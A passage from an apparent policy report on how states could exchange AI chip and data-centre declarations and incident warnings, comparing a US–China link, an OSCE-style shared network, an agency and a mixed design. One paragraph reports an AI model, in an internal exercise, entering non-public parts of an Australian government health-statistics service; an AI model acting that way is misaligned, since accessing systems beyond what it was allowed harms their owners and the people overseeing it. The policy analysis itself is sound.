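| 12 | Access for inspectors | Nearest international airport, contact available at all hours, areas with special rules | Inspectors |

Inspectors can check several fields against one another. The 8,000 chips in field 10, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, give the 20,000 H100-equivalents in field 7. The power figure in field 8 is a rougher check, because newer chips may use less power for the same work. Still, inspectors would want an explanation if the site used all 60 megawatts on the day it opened with only a third of its planned chips.

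The serial numbers in field 11 let inspectors detect chips that a state has counted at two sites or moved without notice. Other governments do not need these numbers to judge a site's size, so there is little reason to send them to everybody.

The parties would also have to agree on what they were counting. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish a chip from the circuit board that carries it, the server that contains several boards and the cluster that connects many servers. A common type of H100 server contains eight chips, so a state that reported "1,000 units" could mean 1,000 chips or 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips.

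Field 9 is the easiest to fill in falsely, because an owner can use many of the same chips both to train and to run models. The entry would mainly give inspectors a statement to compare with what they find.

### How data centres differ from armies

Defence ministries own the tanks they report, but private companies own most large data centres, so a government would first need a law requiring those companies to report. The United States set a precedent in 1998, when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention through a law that bound American companies. The government would also have to set companies an earlier deadline than its own, to leave time to check and correct their returns.

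Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could keep their chips and large data centres. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. This is a heavier burden than reporting alone and would give companies a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

Public records show who owns AI chips better than they show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. The sites it had identified held only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. A declaration of chip locations would therefore add a great deal to what governments could learn from company accounts.

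Companies also have secrets to protect from competitors. The number of chips a company plans to install could reveal when it expects to launch a new service, and a network plan could reveal how it trains its models. The draft treaty limits who can look at training data, requires a record of each access and forbids inspectors to remove storage devices.

The larger problem, which these precautions do not solve, is that the draft would have the technical body pass its information to the American and Chinese governments, whose countries are home to the leading AI companies. A French or Korean company might reasonably fear that its plans would reach its main competitors. Sending full details only to inspectors would reduce this risk, as the OPCW does when it gives governments redacted versions of chemical declarations. But the two governments would then have to trust the inspectors, and the draft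 assumes they will not.

Military and intelligence data centres are closer to the OSCE's usual subject. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. Other states might suspect a government of labelling its most important sites as sensitive to limit physical access.

An agreement would need to specify who reports sites abroad. In the invented example, Norway hosts the building and an American company owns the chips. If both governments declared the chips, other states might count them twice, and if each left it to the other, neither would declare them. The simplest rule is that the host state reports, since it controls access to the building. The draft treaty does this by making each state responsible for chips within its jurisdiction. The host could send a copy to the owner's government, much as a state that wants to visit American troops in Germany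 sends its request to both countries.

Even then, a chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in a fourth country could rent the Norwegian site over the internet. Scher and colleagues would rely on monitoring at the site to detect forbidden training by such customers, including those from countries outside the agreement. A register could list the main customers, but the list might change daily and would be among the owner's most sensitive information.

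Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories, but the parties would still have to decide who would send Taiwan's notices and whether Taiwan would receive any in return.

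## Whether an AI compute agreement needs a shared network

The parties to an AI compute agreement could exchange declarations over private links between pairs of governments, or all use one system, as the OSCE's participating States do. The United States and China have already chosen a private link for warnings about AI incidents. Such a link is less suitable for declarations of chips and data centres, because many countries with something to declare would not be connected to it.

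### The US–China channel and earlier proposals

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where the US proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the governments' mistrust of each other. By the end of that week the two presidents had agreed to set up the notification channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

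The United States and China use different names for the incidents their channel covers. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", from "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement referred to "AI incidents". Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The two terms probably mean the same thing, but an officer on duty would need to know whether a break-in by a small, cheap model counts as an incident.

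The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

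A group of American and Chinese security experts had called for something similar shortly before the September summit. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and a requirement for human control over serious cyberattacks.

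A hotline would help in that scenario only if the government whose system had misbehaved knew about it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, makes this the main objection to copying the bilateral risk-reduction centres. Governments use those centres to report what they have done with their own weapons. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, American regulation of them is light, and some of this year's break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless states also regulate the companies. That is convincing, but it applies just as much to a shared network, because a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

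*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) treats the planned channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement. A warning can be useful without verification, since the government that receives it can look for the intruder in its own systems. A declaration that a country has 60,000 chips is much less useful if nobody can check it.

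### The case for bilateral centres

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips go, in a database described in its *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that, in the results published in October, the United States accounted for 72 per cent of the capacity acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 per cent. An agreement between the two would therefore cover roughly four fifths of the total.

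Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the US government could get reports from these five companies, it would have most of the information it needed.

The United States and China are likely to keep owning most of the world's AI compute in the near future. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's capacity, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. That leaves about 69 per cent for the United States, so the two countries together would own about 84 per cent.

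Two governments can also start a channel sooner than a larger group can, though the historical record only partly supports this. Washington and Moscow took 22 months to get from their decision to study risk-reduction centres to a signed agreement. The CSCE states negotiated the whole Vienna Document 1990, including the network, in 20 months. Washington and Moscow then opened their centres in six and a half months, while the CSCE network took almost a year to start.

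The US–Soviet link was complete on its first day, but only about half the states had joined the CSCE network by the end of 1992, and some still had not joined a decade later. A multilateral compute agreement might get its server running quickly and then wait years for the last few ministries to connect.

The main advantage of a private link is that two rivals can agree on exactly what each will reveal to the other, without asking what 18 more governments want to know. A private link also reduces the risk of leaks, because a file sent to 20 governments gives a spy 20 places to look for it, and any recipient can pass it on. But who reads the file matters more than how many do. A bilateral exchange would still send an American company's plans for a new data centre to China, and the company probably worries more about China reading them than about Norway doing so.

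The politics of late 2026 also favour a bilateral arrangement. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A data exchange would restrict states much less than global regulation would, and the Vienna Document, for example, sets no limits on the size of armies. But a proposal for a 20-state system would still have to overcome Trump's objection to global rules, which a US–China link does not face.

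### The case for a shared network

The United States and China have most of the computing capacity but do not make most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory they need. Anyone looking for undeclared chips would want to compare the number leaving the factories with the number arriving in data centres, but a US–China exchange would include only part of that information.

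The countries that host data centres matter too. Europe 2031 notes that companies are planning data centres of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. In mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The US evidently believes that Chinese companies use a significant amount of computing power in third countries. Under a bilateral agreement, it would have to ask China about those sites or rely on its own intelligence. If the host countries also took part, their governments could declare the sites themselves.

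Incidents also affect countries other than the United States and China. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individuals. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia. The United States can always telephone an ally, but an up-to-date list of contact points would also work for countries that rarely speak to each other.

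A multilateral channel has been used in this way before. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the American centre tells its OSCE partners who was responsible for cyberattacks, and that it first did so in 2020 to report on the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. One message could inform governments whose own networks might contain the same code. This is only one case, and they do not describe how the other governments responded, but it shows that OSCE cyber notifications have covered real attacks as well as tests and contact details.

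A shared system also makes it easier to give every party the same declaration. With private links, a government sends a separate copy to each partner. It could tell one that it has 40 large sites and another that it has 35, and neither would know unless they compared copies. A single upload to all parties prevents accidental differences and makes deliberate ones harder.

A shared network also makes it easier to notice when a government fails to report. In early 2023 the OSCE's participating States knew exactly which governments had not reported. This did not get Russia to resume reporting, so states still need consequences for failing to report. But governments can hardly agree on a response while they are still finding out who has reported to whom.

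### Miotto's proposal for military AI

The Conflict Prevention Centre runs the OSCE network, and Nicolò Miotto, a researcher who works there, has already proposed using it for AI. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that states voluntarily apply parts of the Vienna Document to weapons that use AI, since the war in Ukraine makes a formal update unlikely.

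States would add AI to the information they exchange on defence planning, including budgets, research, new weapons and military doctrine. They would discuss it at existing OSCE meetings, and a state that deployed a new AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others. If a navigation software failure sent a drone into a rival's airspace, the two governments would use the procedure for hazardous incidents to quickly establish that it was an accident. States could also use the network to keep a shared record of such incidents, including the location, the type of weapon and what went wrong.

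Miotto focuses on hardware because governments are unlikely to let rivals inspect their military software, and because nobody has a reliable way to test whether that software works as intended. Research on similar measures for cybersecurity similarly suggests that rival states will exchange documents on doctrine and organisation but will not let each other watch cyber exercises.

Compute declarations also concentrate on hardware, but the hardware is the chips that companies use to train and run models, mostly for civilian purposes. Miotto's measures apply later, to what an army does with AI once it is inside a tank or a drone. They would be voluntary and would cover equipment that governments own, whereas compute declarations would need laws requiring private owners to report.

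Counting hardware is also more informative for compute than for military equipment. An army can give a tank new navigation software without changing the number of tanks it declares, so the count reveals nothing about AI. The number and type of AI chips in a data centre limit how much training it can do. Other governments would therefore learn more about a country's capacity for AI from compute declarations than from military ones, though they would not learn whether a drone would stray across a border.

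Miotto recommends that states outside the OSCE region build their own tools on the same model. A compute agreement would need its own tools because China, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia are not OSCE participating States. Opening the existing network to them would require the consent of all 57 participating governments, including Russia's.

### An agency that passes on part of what it receives

An international agency could receive full declarations and send the other parties shortened versions, as the OPCW does with chemical weapons declarations. It could also compare declarations in ways that no single government could. Suppose an exporting country reports shipping 10,000 chips to Malaysia, and Malaysia later registers 9,200 of their serial numbers. The agency can see that 800 are missing and ask both governments about them in confidence. To get the same result on a shared network without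 such an agency, the two countries would have to show their serial numbers to all the other parties, or one of them would have to notice the problem itself.

Concentrating this knowledge in one agency also has drawbacks. The agency would hold a list of most of the world's AI chips and plans of the buildings that contain them, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. It would need analysts who understand chips, and AI companies could offer them far higher salaries than it could. The other governments would have to trust that the agency's staff examined every country's returns with equal care.

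The agency's leaders might also be tempted to keep quiet about a discrepancy in a powerful country's declaration, preferring months of private questions to a public dispute that could drive the country out of the agreement. Keeping quiet can be sensible when the discrepancy is 800 chips, which may be a clerical error, but it is much harder to defend when a country has sent no declaration at all. The rules should therefore let the agency investigate discrepancies in private but require it to tell all the parties within days if a declaration is missing.

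### A US–China link and a shared system for declarations

The fourth possibility is to keep the planned US–China link for urgent messages and use a shared system for declarations. If the two governments had only minutes to act, they could question each other without going through a server in another country, and the other parties would still receive the routine data.

Russia's behaviour supports putting warnings and routine declarations in separate agreements. Russia has stopped most other reporting to the United States but still notifies it of missile launches. New START notifications used the same link, so the launch notices survived because they had their own agreement, not their own line. A promise to warn the other side about AI should therefore be separate from the compute agreement, or a dispute about declarations could end both. A separate line would mainly protect against technical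 failures.

The cost of two systems is modest for the United States, whose risk-reduction centre already handles bilateral links and the OSCE network in the same office. The political risk is greater, because once Washington and Beijing have a private line, they may use it to settle questions that concern everybody, and the shared system could become a formality for smaller states. One remedy is a rule that the sender must also give a third country a short warning through the shared system when an incident affects it. This rule would have covered the Australian case.

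Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system. If such a system existed, governments might be able to use it for both urgent messages and declarations.

### Three test cases

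The designs differ most when the number of parties changes or one of them stops reporting. In the table, the groups of 10 and 20 parties both include the United States and China, and the state that stops reporting is one of the other parties.

| Design | 2 parties | 10 parties | 20 parties, one silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral links | 1 link | 45 links | 190 links, and each government notices only its own missing file |
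| Shared network | 2 connections to a server | 10 connections, and everybody can receive the same file | 20 connections, and all 19 others can see the gap |
| Agency | 2 connections and a new staff | 10 connections, and the staff compare confidential data | The agency sees the gap, and the others do if the rules require it to tell them |
| US–China link and shared system | 1 link | 1 link and 10 connections | All 19 others can see the gap, and the US–China link is unaffected |

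If the only parties are the United States and China, a direct link is clearly best. A server would need a host that both trusted, and there would be no other parties to send copies to. An agency could be useful if each side wanted a neutral body to hold its serial numbers, but creating one for two members would probably take longer than negotiating the exchange itself. The two governments should still choose formats that others could use later, because changing formats after several years of declarations would make the old data hard to compare with the new.

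Private links become awkward with ten parties, because connecting every pair would take 45 of them. The governments could manage with 17 if Washington and Beijing were linked to each other and the other eight connected only to those two. The START treaty worked similarly, with four links that all ended in Washington. But the eight would then not receive one another's declarations directly. Japan would have to ask the United States or China what South Korea had reported, and the answer would depend on its relations with them. A shared system needs only ten connections and gives Japan the same access as every other party.

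Ten parties may also be enough to justify an agency, if they include the main exporters and hosts of chips. Without the exporters, the agency would have few shipments to compare with the registers, and a small team of inspectors could handle the confidential fields instead.

If 20 governments exchanged files over private links and one sent nothing, each of the other 19 would be missing a file. Each might suspect a technical fault or wonder whether it was the only one left out, and they would need a meeting or a round of telephone calls to find out. On a shared network, a table of submissions would show all of them the gap the morning after the deadline.

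How much information the other parties would lose depends on which country stopped reporting. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's capacity and China 10 per cent, the other 18 parties share at most 18 per cent, an average of no more than 1 per cent each. The exchange could easily continue without an average member. If China stopped, the others would lose the information that many of them had joined to get. If the United States stopped, the register would no longer cover most of the world's capacity, and China would have little reason to keep reporting.

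No channel can solve that last problem, and a shared system could make it worse. A country that stops sending data can still receive everyone else's, as Russia has done. In a bilateral exchange, the other side can immediately stop sending its own.

The mixed design works best across the three cases. With two parties, it is the link that Washington and Beijing have already agreed to build, and they can add the shared system when other countries join. Its main weakness is that the two may never want to add it. A US–China exchange of declarations that left out the exporters and hosts would still be better than none, since it would cover most of the world's capacity, but it would not be a full register of the world's AI chips.

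### Host, money and formats

The OSCE's experience can inform the practical choices that follow the political decision. To avoid a repeat of the Dutch withdrawal in 2001, a compute agreement should start with two server sites in different countries, each able to run the whole system. Neither should be in the United States or China. A country that makes or re-exports many of the chips would also be an awkward host, because other parties would want to check its declarations especially carefully.

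The running costs should not be an obstacle. The 2021 budget of the OSCE's network unit, split equally among 20 parties, would come to about €32,000 each, although an agency with inspectors would cost far more. If the parties paid in proportion to their computing capacity, the United States would pay about 72 per cent and could shut the system down by withholding its contribution. A cap on any one country's share would prevent this. The last agreed budget should also continue automatically if the parties cannot agree on a new one, as it does in the OSCE.

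Governments should agree on message formats before they choose equipment. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident requires notice, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A faster line would not help with this. Al-Sayed sees a further benefit in short standard messages, because filling them in makes governments start thinking about technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

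The choice of unit can change how powerful a state appears. According to the Epoch AI figures that 何 reports, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing capacity, because it relies more on weaker chips. China's share would therefore look almost twice as large in a declaration that counted chips as in one that counted capacity. States should report both, and the table they used to convert one into the other.

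### Who may read what

Senders on the OSCE network can choose not to send a notification to a particular government, as some have done with Russia. Under a compute agreement, the system should automatically send basic declarations to all parties. Senders need more freedom to choose who receives incident reports, because a description of an unrepaired software flaw could help an attacker.

The harder decision is whether a country that stops reporting should keep receiving information from the others. Cutting it off after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, would stop it from benefiting without contributing and give it a reason to resume reporting. But it might instead leave the agreement or get the files from a friendly government. The cut-off would probably work best if it applied only to declarations and was automatic, so that no government had to propose punishing another. The silent country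 should still receive incident warnings, since a runaway AI agent on its servers would endanger everybody.

The system should also give every sender a receipt from each capital. Governments could then tell a broken station from a government that refuses to read its messages, and nobody could credibly claim that a request had never arrived.

### Encryption that governments can replace

Events in 2026 make it unwise to build any channel around one encryption method. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it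 the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

If a key was designed to take an attacker about 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength cuts that to about 2^64, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real messages. But signatures would let a government prove that nobody had altered its declaration in transit. If a signature method failed after the parties had used it for years, a forger could produce a false declaration that appeared genuine. A shared system offers some protection, because 20 governments would hold copies of the original and could compare them.

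Some governments may also learn of a weakness in encryption before others. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had restricted access to their recent findings and that these posed no immediate threat to the public (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government about the weaknesses. China or France could not be sure that the encryption on a shared network was unaffected, and an American assurance might not satisfy them. The parties could reduce this worry by encrypting messages twice, using methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. The United States and its allies would choose one method and China the other.

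A compute network would also have to be able to replace a broken encryption method quickly. Some OSCE governments were slow to order new stations in 2000. If a new method needed new equipment, the network would have to cut off countries that were slow to buy it or let them continue with broken encryption. The devices should therefore accept a new method as a software update, and every station should already have a tested spare method installed.

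Switching to the spare method should not require consensus, because under the OSCE's rules any government could delay the switch, including one that was secretly reading the traffic. The parties could authorise the operator in advance to switch within a day or two, and set aside money for new devices.

None of this protects messages that somebody has already copied. An intelligence service can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it. By then a list of sites and their sizes may be out of date and harmless, but a network plan could still be valuable to a competitor. The safest course is to keep the most sensitive documents off the network and let inspectors read them at the data centre.
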